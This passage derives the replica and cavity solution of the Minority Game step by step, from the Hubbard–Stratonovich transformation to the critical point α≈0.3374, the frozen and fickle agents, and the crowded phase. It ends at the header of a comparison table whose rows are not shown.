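The square of $A_a^{\mu}$ multiplies table entries of different agents together, so they can't be averaged one at a time. The remedy is a standard identity, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation. If z is a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0 and variance 1), the average of $e^{-\mathrm{i}xz}$ over z is $e^{-x^2/2}$, where the upright i is the square root of −1. Reading the identity from right to left replaces a square in the exponent by a linear term, at the price of one extra random variable. With one such variable $z_a$ for each replica,

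$$\prod_{a} e^{-\beta (A_a^{\mu})^2/P} = \mathbb{E}_z\exp\Big(-\mathrm{i}\sqrt{2\beta/P}\,\sum_a z_a A_a^{\mu}\Big) .$$

Every table entry now sits in an exponential of its own, $e^{-\mathrm{i}k a}$, where a is the entry and

$$k = \sqrt{2\beta/P}\,\sum_a z_a\,\frac{1\pm m_i^a}{2}$$

with the plus sign for the first table and the minus sign for the second. Since the entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is cos k. And since k is of order 1/√P, cos k is almost exactly $e^{-k^2/2}$. For k = 0.1 the two are 0.995004 and 0.995012.

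The replacement introduces negligible error in a large game. The first neglected term in the logarithm is $-k^4/12$, which is of order 1/P² per entry. Over all 2NP entries, the total error is of order N/P = 1/α, which stays finite as the population grows, while the retained terms grow in proportion to N.

Only the mean and variance of the entries remain after this step, so Marsili and colleagues conclude that any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 would lead to the same result. This explains why the Oxford group's version of the game, with continuous bids, behaves like the version with bids of +1 and −1.

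Multiplying the factors for all agents requires one small sum per agent,

$$\frac{(1+m_i^a)(1+m_i^b)}{4}+\frac{(1-m_i^a)(1-m_i^b)}{4} = \frac{1+m_i^a m_i^b}{2} ,$$

and the whole factor for one pattern becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\exp\Big[-\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}\sum_{a,b}z_a z_b\,(1+Q_{ab})\Big] ,$$

where $Q_{ab}$ is the average of the product $m_i^a m_i^b$ over all agents. What is left is a Gaussian integral over $z_1,\dots,z_n$, which equals one over the square root of a determinant. The P = αN patterns each contribute the same factor, so

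$$\mathbb{E}[Z^n] = \int \prod_{a,i} dm_i^a\;\exp\Big[-\frac{\alpha N}{2}\ln\det M\Big], \qquad M_{ab} = \delta_{ab}+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}(1+Q_{ab}) ,$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise.

Averaging removes the random tables. Before the average, agents interacted within each replica, but the replicas did not interact with one another. Now the replicas interact because they all had the same tables, but only through the numbers $Q_{ab}$.

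### Overlaps

The overlap $Q_{ab}$ measures how similar the configurations of replicas a and b are. A replica's overlap with itself, $Q_{aa}$, is the average of $m_i^2$. Two replicas in the same configuration also have an overlap of $Q_{aa}$, while two with unrelated configurations have an overlap close to zero.

The next step sorts configurations by their overlaps. Insert a delta function that fixes each $Q_{ab}$ at a chosen value, integrate over those values, and write the delta function as an integral over a second variable $r_{ab}$. This is the same trade as before, because it turns a constraint that ties all the agents together into an exponent that is a sum over agents. The integral over the $m_i^a$ then splits into N identical integrals, one per agent, and

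$$\mathbb{E}[Z^n] = \int dQ\,dr\;e^{-\beta n N F(Q,r)} ,$$

$$F = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta n}\ln\det M+\frac{\alpha\beta}{2n}\sum_{a,b}r_{ab}Q_{ab}-\frac{1}{\beta n}\ln\int_{-1}^{1}\prod_a ds_a\,\exp\Big[\frac{\alpha\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a,b}r_{ab}s_as_b\Big] .$$

The variable $s_a$ is the $m_i$ of one representative agent in replica $a$. The function $F$ is a free energy per agent, and the population size $N$ now appears only as a factor multiplying $F$.

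That makes the remaining integral easy for large N. In an integral of $e^{Ng}$ with N = 10,000, a point where g is 0.01 below its peak has a weight of $e^{-100}$ relative to the peak, so practically everything comes from the peak. This is the saddle-point method. Evaluating $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ requires only the values of $Q_{ab}$ and $r_{ab}$ at which all derivatives of F vanish. (It is safer to ask for vanishing derivatives than for a minimum. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of replicas, a negative number when n is between 0 and 1, and this turns some minima into maxima.)

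### Replica symmetry and the limit n → 0

F still depends on two n-by-n matrices, and a matrix with 0.01 rows means nothing. The calculation can only continue if the matrices have a form in which n enters as an ordinary number. The simplest such form treats all replicas alike:

$$Q_{aa}=Q,\quad Q_{ab}=q,\qquad r_{aa}=R,\quad r_{ab}=r \qquad (a\neq b) .$$

This is the assumption of replica symmetry, and it leaves four unknown numbers. Q is the average of $m_i^2$ in one replica, and q is the overlap between two different ones. Write

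$$\chi = \frac{\beta(Q-q)}{\alpha} .$$

The matrix M then has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 + χ and one equal to 1 + χ + nβ(1+q)/α. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which for small n is

$$\ln\det M \approx n\ln(1+\chi)+\frac{n\beta}{\alpha}\,\frac{1+q}{1+\chi} .$$

In the last term of F, the part with equal coefficients r is $r(\sum_a s_a)^2$. This is a square in an exponent, so we can apply the Gaussian trick again, with a new standard Gaussian variable x. Given x, the replicas no longer interact, so the integral over all the $s_a$ is the nth power of a single integral. For small n, the logarithm of the average of an nth power is n times the average of the logarithm, by the replica identity.

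Every term in F is now a multiple of n divided by n, and the limit n → 0 gives the replica-symmetric free energy:

$$F_{RS} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\ln(1+\chi)+\frac{1+q}{2(1+\chi)}+\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}(RQ-rq)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\int_{-1}^{1}ds\,e^{-\beta V(s)} ,$$

$$V(s) = \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}(r-R)\,s^2-\sqrt{\alpha r}\,x\,s .$$

Two of the four conditions for a saddle point are simple algebra. Setting the derivatives with respect to q and Q to zero gives

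$$r = \frac{1+q}{\alpha^2(1+\chi)^2}, \qquad \alpha\beta(r-R) = \frac{1}{1+\chi} ,$$

and putting these into V gives

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{1+\chi}\left[\frac{s^2}{2}-x\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+q}{\alpha}}\,\right] .$$

### Cooling down to a single agent

The last step is to let β go to infinity. If H has a single minimum, every replica ends up there, so q approaches Q. Their difference shrinks at the same rate as 1/β, so its product with β, written χ, stays finite and still contributes to the result.

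In the one-variable example H = 3 + m², m fluctuates around zero at low temperature with variance 1/(2β), so β times the variance is 1/2. Adding −hm to H shifts the minimum to m = h/2, so the minimum also moves by 1/2 per unit of h. The same relation between fluctuations and response holds in the game, so χ measures how strongly the agents' behaviour responds to a small perturbation and is called the susceptibility.

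At low temperature the minimum of V dominates the integral over s. With

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1+Q}}$$

and the constant factor 1/(1+χ) left aside, the problem of N interacting agents has become a problem for one agent: minimise

$$\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{x\,s}{\lambda}, \qquad -1\le s\le 1 ,$$

where x is a standard Gaussian variable. The solution is

$$s^*(x) = \begin{cases} x/\lambda & \text{if } |x|\le\lambda ,\\ \mathrm{sign}(x) & \text{if } |x|>\lambda .\end{cases}$$

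The value $s^*$ is the agent's $m_i$, and drawing x many times reproduces the whole population. If λ = 1, an agent with x = 0.4 is fickle, with $m_i$ = 0.4, while an agent with x = 1.7 is frozen at 1. The 2P random entries in an agent's two tables reduce to one number, x. De Martino and Marsili show the same reduction in a model of N species that compete for resources, where the calculation ends with a single "effective species".

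The solution also gives the distribution of $m_i$. Agents with |x| > λ are frozen, half at +1 and half at −1. The fickle agents contribute a Gaussian density $\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-\lambda^2m^2/2}$ between −1 and 1. Challet and colleagues write this distribution with a weight φ on each end point and call φ the fraction of frozen agents, but the frozen fraction is 2φ.

### The closed equations

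Q appears in λ, and λ determines how the agents behave, which in turn determines Q. The remaining two saddle-point conditions close this loop. The derivative with respect to R gives $Q = \mathbb{E}_x[s^{*2}]$, which just confirms that Q is the average of $m_i^2$. The derivative with respect to r gives

$$\frac{\chi}{1+\chi} = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x[x\,s^*(x)] .$$

Both averages are elementary. The fraction of fickle agents is the probability that |x| is at most λ,

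$$f = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. For a Gaussian variable, the average of $x\,s^*(x)$ equals the average slope of $s^*$. The slope is 1/λ for fickle agents and 0 for frozen ones, so $\mathbb{E}_x[x\,s^*] = f/\lambda$. Frozen agents contribute 1 − f to Q, and fickle agents contribute the average of x²/λ² over |x| ≤ λ. Together:

$$Q = 1-f+\frac{f}{\lambda^2}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-\lambda^2/2}}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha = \lambda^2(1+Q), \qquad \chi = \frac{f}{\alpha-f} .$$

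The first equation can't be solved for λ in closed form, but if we choose λ first, we can find α and the other quantities by substitution. For λ = 1, the fickle fraction is 0.683 and Q is 0.516, so α is 1.516 and χ is 0.819.

The lowest value of H per agent is the value of $F_{RS}$ at the saddle point. The first term vanishes because of the factor 1/β. In the rest, the terms proportional to Q/(1+χ) cancel, and what remains is

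$$\frac{H}{N} = \frac{1+Q}{2(1+\chi)}-\frac{(1+Q)\,\chi}{2(1+\chi)^2} = \frac{1+Q}{2(1+\chi)^2} .$$

Because 1/(1+χ) equals 1 − f/α, H/N also equals $\frac{1}{2}(1+Q)(1-f/\alpha)^2$. At λ = 1 it is 0.229. When α is very large, Q and χ go to zero and H/N goes to 1/2, its value before the agents have learned anything.

These formulas hold only for f < α. As f approaches α, the susceptibility diverges and H goes to zero. This happens at the critical point, α = 0.3374. Above that point, the loss per agent follows from the identity in the previous section, σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2.

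### Published versions of the formulas

The same solution appears in several notations. Marsili and colleagues use probabilities instead of $m_i$. Their G is the average over agents of the summed squares of the probabilities of the tables. With two tables these probabilities are (1 + $m_i$)/2 and (1 − $m_i$)/2, whose squares add up to (1 + $m_i^2$)/2, so

$$G = \frac{1+Q}{2}, \qquad \frac{H}{N} = \frac{G}{(1+\chi)^2} .$$

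The appendix of Challet and Marsili's *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* gives the most explicit printed equations for two tables. These equations also allow some patterns to occur more often than others, and they reduce to the ones above when all patterns are equally frequent.

| Symbol used here | Challet and colleagues | Marsili and colleagues | Challet and Marsili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 2G − 1 | Q |
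| χ | χ/α | χ | χ |
| λ | z | 1/(y√2) | ζ |

Pištěk and Slanina (2011), in *Diversity of scales makes an advantage*, solve a game in which agents differ in how much they add to A, as trucks take up more of a road than cars. If all agents count equally, their solution is the one above, with their ζ equal to λ/√2. De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, print the last term of the free energy with a plus sign, but the correct sign is minus, as above.

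### The same equations without replicas

The formula for H has a simple interpretation, which leads to a second derivation without replicas. This derivation uses the cavity method, which compares a large game that has already settled with the same game plus one more pattern or agent.

The quantity χ measures how strongly agents counteract a small outside push on A. If something outside the game raises A by a small amount ε on one pattern, agents respond by leaning the other way, which reduces the shift to ε/(1+χ). Barato, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of meta-order in the Minority Game*, obtained this factor from a replica calculation for a related game in which agents hold one table and may sit out a round. They added a trader who always buys a fixed amount h, on every pattern. After the other agents had adapted, the average of A had shifted by h/(1+χ), and their simulations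 agreed with the formula.

Now add one new pattern to the settled game. The agents' $m_i$ took shape without it, so they are independent of the tables' entries for it. An agent's average action on the new pattern is $\omega_i+\xi_i m_i$, whose square has an average of $(1+m_i^2)/2$ over the possible entries. The average of A on the new pattern therefore starts out with variance N(1+Q)/2. Once the agents respond, A shrinks by the factor 1/(1+χ), and its average square becomes

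$$\frac{N(1+Q)}{2(1+\chi)^2} ,$$

which is H, since the new pattern is no different from the old ones.

Next add a new agent. Before it does anything, it faces the field $h=\overline{\xi\langle A\rangle}$, where the $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ come from the settled game. This is a sum of P independent terms with random signs, so it is Gaussian, and its variance is H/(2P). If the agent leans by m, it adds $\xi^{\mu}m$ to A on each pattern, of which a fraction 1/(1+χ) survives the others' response. The average drift of its score difference is then proportional to

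$$-h-\frac{m}{2(1+\chi)} ,$$

which vanishes at m = −2(1+χ)h. Inserting the variance of h and the formula for H shows that this m is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{(1+Q)/\alpha}$, or 1/λ. An agent for which it falls outside the range from −1 to 1 freezes at the nearer end. This is the one-agent problem again, and x is the field that the rest of the population exerts on the newcomer, rescaled and with its sign reversed.

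The equation for χ comes from adding up the agents' responses to the push ε. If A on the pattern ends up changing by δA, the field on agent i changes by $\xi_i^{\mu}\,\delta A/P$, and a fickle agent's $m_i$ changes by −2(1+χ) times that. Frozen agents don't respond. On any pattern about half of the fN fickle agents have tables that disagree, so their combined response changes A by −(1+χ)(f/α) δA. Hence

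$$\delta A = \varepsilon-(1+\chi)\frac{f}{\alpha}\,\delta A ,$$

and inserting δA = ε/(1+χ) gives χ/(1+χ) = f/α, as before.

This derivation isn't a proof either, because it assumes that one extra agent or pattern disturbs the others only slightly and that their responses don't systematically reinforce each other. But its weak points differ from those of the replica method.

### How far to trust it

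For whole numbers n, everything up to the saddle point is ordinary mathematics, with errors that become negligible as N grows. The step from n = 1, 2, 3, … to n = 0 is doubtful, because a function's values at the whole numbers don't determine it in between. For example, sin(πn) is zero at every whole number but has slope π at n = 0. Adding it to $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ would change $\mathbb{E}[\ln Z]$, the slope at n = 0, by π without changing any whole-number value. Pištěk and Slanina call the existence and uniqueness of the continuation an open question in mathematical physics.

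The calculation also assumes, without proof, that two limits can be exchanged. The identity for the logarithm requires n to go to zero at fixed population size N, before N goes to infinity, but the saddle-point method requires N to go to infinity first, at fixed n. The calculation takes the limits in the second of these orders.

The assumption of replica symmetry is better justified here than in many other problems. It fails in a typical spin glass because two replicas may fall into the same energy valley or into different ones, so some pairs are much more similar than others, and a single number q can't describe them all. In the Minority Game, H is convex, so at any temperature the weight $e^{-\beta H}$ has a single peak or a single connected plateau, with no separate valleys. De Martino and Marsili note in their review that the replica-symmetric assumption gives exact results when the function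 has a unique minimum, as H does above the critical point.

Replica symmetry can also be tested directly, with a method de Almeida and Thouless devised for spin glasses. The test makes small changes to the matrices $Q_{ab}$ and $r_{ab}$ that treat some pairs of replicas differently from others, and checks whether the saddle point is stable against them. Challet and colleagues, and De Martino and Marsili, both report that the solution at η = 0 is stable at every α. It becomes unstable only when agents start to allow for their own impact. De Martino and Marsili also found no finite critical temperature at which the replica-symmetric solution changes character as the temperature is lowered to zero.

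Coolen and Heimel solved the dynamics without replicas and found the same critical point. Below that point the replicas remain symmetric, but the minimum is a flat region instead of a single configuration. Two replicas can be at different points in that region, so q stays below Q however low the temperature. As Marsili and colleagues explain, the calculation at η = 0 then averages over the whole region and doesn't describe the state that any particular population reaches.

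## The two phases the solution predicts

Choosing a value of λ and working out the other quantities from it shows which game that value describes.

Take λ = 0.79. The fraction of fickle agents is f = erf(0.79/√2) = 0.570. The formula for Q then gives

$$Q = 1 - 0.570 + \frac{0.570}{0.624} - 0.739 = 0.604 ,$$

and α = λ²(1+Q) = 0.624 × 1.604 = 1.001. So this value of λ describes a game with as many patterns as agents. Lowering it to 0.7894 gives α = 1 to three decimal places, with χ = 1.33, H/N = 0.148 and σ²/N = 0.346. The same steps for other values of λ give the following table.

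| α | λ | Q | Fickle fraction f | χ | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.995 | 3 | 0.111 | 0.997 | 0.11 | 0.450 | 0.895 |
| 4.921 | 2 | 0.230 | 0.954 | 0.24 | 0.400 | 0.785 |
| 1.516 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.683 | 0.82 | 0.229 | 0.471 |
| 1.000 | 0.789 | 0.605 | 0.570 | 1.33 | 0.148 | 0.346 |
| 0.435 | 0.5 | 0.741 | 0.383 | 7.34 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| 0.3374 | 0.436 | 0.772 | 0.337 | infinite | 0 | 0.114 |

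Agents flipping coins would lose 1 each per round. When α is large, Q is close to 1/α, and the predictable and random parts of the loss are each close to ½(1 − 1/α), so σ²/N is roughly 1 − 1/α. With ten patterns per agent, learning therefore reduces the loss by only about a tenth. With equal numbers of patterns and agents, the loss is about a third of the coin-flipping level, and at the bottom of the table it is about a ninth.

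The last row is the critical point. It's where f equals α, and putting that condition into the formula for Q leaves an equation for λ alone:

$$\lambda\,(2-f) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\lambda^2/2} .$$

The equation's solution is λ = 0.4363, which gives the critical value α = 0.3374 for agents with two tables. A game with 101 agents is therefore critical at about 34 patterns. Heimel and Coolen, in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, reached the same equation by following the learning over time.

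### Frozen and fickle agents

In the distribution of $m_i$, the frozen agents form spikes at 1 and −1, and the fickle agents form part of a bell curve between them. At α = 1, each spike contains 21.5% of the agents.

The shape of the middle piece changes a lot with α. At α = 10 the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1/3 and lies almost entirely between −1 and 1, so most agents use their tables about equally and only 0.27% are frozen. At the critical point its standard deviation is 2.3 and the part between −1 and 1 is nearly flat, so a fickle agent is almost as likely to play one table 95% of the time as to split its play evenly. There, 66% of agents are frozen, more than at any α above the critical point.

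The frozen fraction falls from 32% at α = 1.5 to 4.6% at α = 4.9, which corresponds to an exponential decline with a rate of about 0.57. Challet and Marsili measured a slower rate of 0.37 in simulations that used the original one-point reward instead of the linear payoff, but it isn't clear that the change in payoff explains the whole difference.

Challet and Marsili also stated that frozen agents earn more on average than fickle ones. According to the cavity argument, which adds one agent to a settled game, a frozen agent loses 0.06 per round on average at α = 1 and a fickle agent loses 0.56. Weighted by the number of agents in each group, these losses average 0.346, the figure in the table. Much of a fickle agent's loss comes from its own random switching, which a frozen agent avoids.

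At the critical point frozen agents break even, and the fickle third of the population bears the entire loss.

### Counting agents and patterns

The critical point falls where f = α, meaning there are exactly as many fickle agents as patterns. This has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on the replica method.

A fickle agent's two scores must drift at the same rate, so for every fickle agent i

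$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\langle A^{\mu}\rangle = 0 .$$

We can read this as a condition on the P biases $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$. Each fickle agent adds one linear equation that the biases must satisfy. If there are fewer equations than biases, some of the biases can be nonzero. If there are P independent equations, every bias must be zero, and then H = 0.

Frozen agents add no equation because the scores of their tables can drift apart. They also can't help cancel a bias, since they always play their better table.

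Suppose there are 1000 patterns and agents join the game one after another, with time to settle after each arrival. With 100 agents, nearly all are fickle, so about 100 equations constrain 1000 biases. The number of fickle agents rises to 570 when there are 1000 agents and to about 880 when there are 2300. It reaches 1000 when there are 2964 agents, and the last bias disappears. The fickle fraction falls from nearly 1 to about a third over this range, but the population grows faster than the fraction falls, so the number of fickle agents keeps rising.

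Marsili and colleagues get the same answer with a different count. They treat each agent's probability of playing each table as an unknown, leaving out tables the agent has abandoned. A frozen agent plays one table and a fickle agent plays two, so there are (1+f)N unknowns. There are at most P equations from the patterns, plus N from the requirement that each agent's probabilities add up to 1. The number of unknowns equals the maximum number of equations when f = α.

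*On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) gives a geometric version of the argument, in which freezing removes agents from the dynamics and leaves fN effective dimensions. It then extends the argument to a large class of Minority Games. A phase with no predictability can occur only if the geometric picture applies to a finite fraction of the agents.

The same count explains why the formula for σ² works above the critical point. Every change in the agents' scores is a combination of P possible changes, one per pattern. Marsili and Challet point out that when there are fewer fickle agents than patterns, these changes can produce any combination of fickle agents' score differences. The scores can then vary independently of each other and of their initial values, so neither the learning rate nor the initial scores affect σ² in this phase. With more fickle agents than patterns,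 some combinations of scores never change, so the game continues to depend on its initial scores.

### How the bias vanishes

To see how fast H vanishes and χ diverges near the critical point, insert the formula for Q into α = λ²(1+Q):

$$\alpha = \lambda^2(2-f) + f - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\lambda\,e^{-\lambda^2/2} .$$

The derivative of f with respect to λ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$, and most terms cancel when we differentiate α, leaving

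$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\lambda} = 2\lambda(2-f) .$$

But the equation for the critical point says that λ(2−f) is equal to the derivative of f. So at that point f changes exactly half as fast as α. If α is a small distance δ above its critical value $\alpha_c$, then α − f is about δ/2, and

$$\chi \approx \frac{2\alpha_c}{\delta} \approx \frac{0.67}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{H}{N} \approx \frac{1+Q}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{2\alpha_c}\right)^2 \approx 1.95\,\delta^2 .$$

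Marsili and colleagues give the same two powers, 1/δ for the susceptibility and δ² for the predictability, without the coefficients. Halving the distance to the critical point cuts the predictability to about a quarter. The approximation is good only near the critical point. At λ = 0.45, where δ = 0.020, it gives H/N = 0.00079, while the full equations give 0.00072.

The susceptibility diverges because the bottom of the energy valley becomes flat in some directions. The curvature of H in the directions open to fickle agents comes from their couplings $J_{ij}$, and De Martino and Marsili use random matrix theory to find the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix:

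$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{f}{\alpha}}\right)^2 .$$

The smallest eigenvalue is 0.23 at α = 10, 0.03 at α = 1 and zero at the critical point. Near the critical point, a small push in the corresponding direction moves the agents a long way. The average inverse eigenvalue is 2/(1 − f/α), which again gives χ = f/(α − f).

The large response also slows the score drift that keeps agents frozen, because a frozen agent's better table pulls ahead at a rate proportional to 1/(1+χ), which falls to zero as the critical point approaches. Just above that point, two thirds of the population is still frozen. Below it, the frozen fraction dropped abruptly to zero in Challet and Marsili's simulations, which is consistent with no bias remaining to drive any agent's scores apart.

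### Predictable and unpredictable games

According to Yeung and Zhang, the phase above the critical α is variously called asymmetric, predictable, uncrowded or dilute, and the one below is called symmetric, unpredictable or crowded. The symmetry is between the two sides. The rules favour neither side, but above the critical point one side wins more often than the other on a given pattern because of the random draw of strategy tables.

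A newcomer who exploited this on every pattern would earn the average of $|\langle A^{\mu}\rangle|$ minus 1 per round.

In a game with 1000 agents and 1000 patterns, H is about 148, so a typical bias is about 12. The biases are Gaussian, so their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, or about 9.7. The newcomer would therefore gain about 9.7 − 1 = 8.7 per round, while the average participant loses 0.35.

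The thousand learning agents leave this much bias because they have too few adjustable choices to remove it. The newcomer needs a table with the right entry for nearly all of the 1000 patterns, whereas each agent has only two tables drawn at random. Against the same biases, a random table gains or loses only about 0.4 per round, before subtracting the loss caused by its own impact. Each agent therefore exploits only a little of the bias.

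When agents join at a fixed number of patterns, H per agent falls steadily, as the table shows. Total H, which determines the newcomer's gain, first rises, because each new agent helps remove the bias but also brings fixed actions that add to it. Marsili and colleagues and De Martino and Marsili both describe H as falling when agents join, which is true of H per agent. For 1000 patterns, total H is about 45 with 100 agents, peaks at about 154 with some 770 agents (α ≈ 1.3), and then falls to zero at 2964 agents.

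Below the critical α, the newcomer has no bias to exploit on any pattern, and its own impact would make it lose 1 per round on average.

In the asymmetric phase, the winning side also tends to repeat. When Challet and Marsili ran a game with 64 patterns at α = 0.5 for a million rounds, the side that won on one appearance of a pattern tended to win on the next. This tendency weakened as α decreased towards the critical value. Heimel and Coolen show that the correlation between the values of A at two widely separated times decays to a nonzero value, which per agent is exactly (1+Q)/[2(1+χ)²], or H/N.

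### Tests against simulation

The numbers in the table depend on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong. Learning agents must end up at the minimum of H, and the replica method must compute this minimum correctly. The early tests checked both assumptions by simulating the learning, minimising H numerically for the same kind of random tables, and plotting both results against the theoretical curve.

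Challet and colleagues did this with 64 patterns and averaged over 200 deals of the tables. Their populations were small, with only 64 agents at α = 1 and about 190 at the critical point. Marsili and colleagues fixed the population at 101 and varied the number of patterns. They averaged over 100 deals and waited 100P rounds before measuring, which is about 10,000 rounds at α = 1. Their agents always played the table with the higher score, so the learning rate was infinite. This makes it a harder test, because the derivation of the learning dynamics assumes a finite rate and takes the limit of a large population first.

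Above the critical point, both papers report full agreement between the three, though neither quantifies the remaining error. This is good evidence that the solution works for populations of a hundred or so, and that any errors in the non-rigorous steps are too small to see in σ² at that size. Below the critical point, the simulated σ² rises much faster than the theory predicts as α falls, but numerical minimisation of H still follows the theory, so the replica step is not the source of the discrepancy.

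However, σ² is a sum of two parts, and errors in them could cancel. Heimel and Coolen instead measured Q and the frozen fraction, in a version of the game in which agents update their scores only after averaging over all the patterns. They ran 4000 agents for more than 1000 updates, starting from different initial scores. Each data point came from a single run with one deal of the tables, yet the points agreed very well with the theory above the critical α, whatever the initial scores. This supports the assumption that practically every large deal gives the same result.

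They found that σ² can't be written exactly in terms of long-run averages such as Q and χ, because it also depends on how agents' choices are correlated over short times. For their version of the game, they used an approximation that ignores how a fickle agent's past choices feed back on its own scores. The replica solution instead assumes that different agents' choices fluctuate independently, but Marsili and Challet's argument for this was not fully rigorous. The values of Q, f and H in the table are therefore better established than those of σ².

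## The crowded phase, where the minimum is not unique

With 1000 agents and 100 patterns, the agents can remove every bias from the game in infinitely many ways. Setting each average $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ to zero gives 100 linear equations for 1000 unknown $m_i$, so the solutions fill a flat space of 900 dimensions. Only solutions with every $m_i$ between −1 and 1 are available to the agents. These solutions form a connected region because H is convex.

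Having more agents than patterns doesn't guarantee that such a region exists, because the equations have solutions with every $m_i$ in the allowed range only when α is below 0.3374. At α = 0.5 they still have solutions, but each has at least one $m_i$ outside that range.

H is zero throughout the region, so minimising it doesn't determine which point the population reaches, and the agents' losses depend on that point. If they learn slowly, σ² = N(1 − Q)/2, and when there are few patterns, Q can be close to 0 or 1.

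### Combinations of scores that never change

Let $y_i = \Gamma(U_{+,i}-U_{-,i})/2$, so that agent i's choice probabilities at any moment correspond to $\tanh y_i$. When pattern μ comes up, $y_i$ changes by $-\Gamma\xi_i^{\mu}A/P$, so after any number of rounds

$$y_i(t) = y_i(0) + \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} c_{\mu}(t)\,\xi_i^{\mu} ,$$

where the P numbers $c_{\mu}$ contain the whole effect of the game's history. As Marsili and Challet point out, it follows that if some weights $v_i$ satisfy $\sum_i v_i\xi_i^{\mu}=0$ for every pattern, the combination $\sum_i v_i y_i$ keeps its initial value for ever. With 1000 agents and 100 patterns there are 900 independent combinations of this kind.

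The earlier game with one pattern and two agents, where $H=(m_1+m_2)^2$, has one such combination. Both agents' scores change by the same amount in every round, so $y_1-y_2$ is constant. H vanishes when $y_1=-y_2$. If the agents start with equal scores, slow learning brings them to $y_1=y_2=0$, where they flip coins and their combined loss averages 2 per round. If they start with $y_1=4$ and $y_2=0$, they end at 2 and −2. Then $m_1$ = 0.964 and $m_2$ = −0.964, and their combined loss averages 0.14 per round.

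Some combinations of score gaps are also constant for α between 0.3374 and 1, but they have no lasting effect there because the score gaps of frozen agents grow without limit and can absorb any initial difference. Below the critical point the gaps do not grow this way, so the initial differences persist.

For very slow learners this determines the final state completely. It must satisfy $\operatorname{arctanh} m_i = y_i(0)+\sum_\mu c_\mu\xi_i^\mu$ for some numbers $c_\mu$, and H must be zero. These are exactly the conditions for minimising

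$$\sum_i\big[\psi(m_i)-y_i(0)\,m_i\big], \qquad \psi(m)=\tfrac12\big[(1+m)\ln(1+m)+(1-m)\ln(1-m)\big]$$

over the region where H = 0. The function ψ is close to m²/2 when m is small and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

If all scores start equal, the $y_i(0)$ vanish and the agents end up committing to their tables as little as the condition H = 0 allows. If every agent starts with a strong preference, the term with $y_i(0)$ outweighs ψ, and the agents keep their initial favourites as far as the condition allows. The problem is then a linear program, which maximises a linear function under P linear equations. Its solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, where only P of the $m_i$ are strictly between −1 and 1, so there are exactly as many fickle agents as patterns.

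### Selecting one state in the replica calculation

The replica calculation has no initial scores, so Marsili and Challet select a state by another route. They add a small term to H,

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i (m_i-s^*)^2 ,$$

which favours configurations near a chosen value s*, and let κ go to zero at the end. (They call the strength η, but it has nothing to do with the credit η for market impact.) If each agent's initial favourite counts as its first table, s* = 0 corresponds to equal initial scores and a positive s* to biased ones. The one-agent problem becomes to minimise

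$$\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{x\,s}{\lambda}+\frac{\kappa(1+\chi)}{2}\,(s-s^*)^2 .$$

Above the critical point the susceptibility χ is finite, so the new term vanishes as κ → 0. Below it, only the new term resists movement along the flat directions. There χ grows like 1/κ and the product κ(1 + χ) tends to a finite number, so the term still affects the answer in the limit κ → 0.

With s* = 0 the term just adds to the coefficient of s². The solution is again $x/z_0$, cut off at −1 and 1, but with a new threshold $z_0$ in place of λ. The formulas for f and Q keep their form, with $z_0$ in place of λ. Because χ is infinite, χ/(1 + χ) is 1, and the condition that used to determine χ now determines α:

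$$\alpha = \frac{f^2}{z_0^2\,(1+Q)} .$$

Above the critical point the relation was α = λ²(1 + Q), so any threshold λ that describes an uncrowded game at some α also describes a crowded one at f²/α. For example, λ = 3 gives Q = 0.111 at both α ≈ 10 and α ≈ 0.1.

The quadratic term only approximates the function ψ that slow learners minimise. At m = 0.5 the quadratic term is 0.125 and ψ is 0.131, and the difference grows as m approaches 1. Marsili and Challet tested the resulting family of states at α = 0.1, with 320 agents and Γ = 0.1. They varied the initial bias and measured Q and the average of $m_i$, taking $m_i$ as positive when it points towards the strategy agent i initially favoured. The pairs of values fell on the theoretical curve.

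### Equal and biased initial scores

For strong biases, Heimel and De Martino used a simpler method in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game* (2001). They assumed that the susceptibility stays infinite everywhere below the critical point. The relation χ = f/(α − f) then gives f = α, in agreement with the corner argument above. They solved erf(λ/√2) = α for λ and inserted the result in the usual formula for Q, which gave values that matched their simulations very well.

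Only a small part of the bell curve lies between the two cut-offs at small α, so the fickle agents' $m_i$ are spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, and their average square is about 1/3. Everyone else has $m_i^2$ = 1. Hence 1 − Q ≈ 2α/3 and

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \approx \frac{\alpha}{3} .$$

The loss per agent therefore goes to zero linearly with α, as Marsili and Challet also found. The group's total loss per round is about P/3, however many agents there are. With 100 patterns, it is about 33 for both 1000 and 10,000 agents.

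The table compares the two kinds of start for slow learners.

| α | Q, equal scores | σ²/N, equal scores | Q, strong bias | σ²/N, strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
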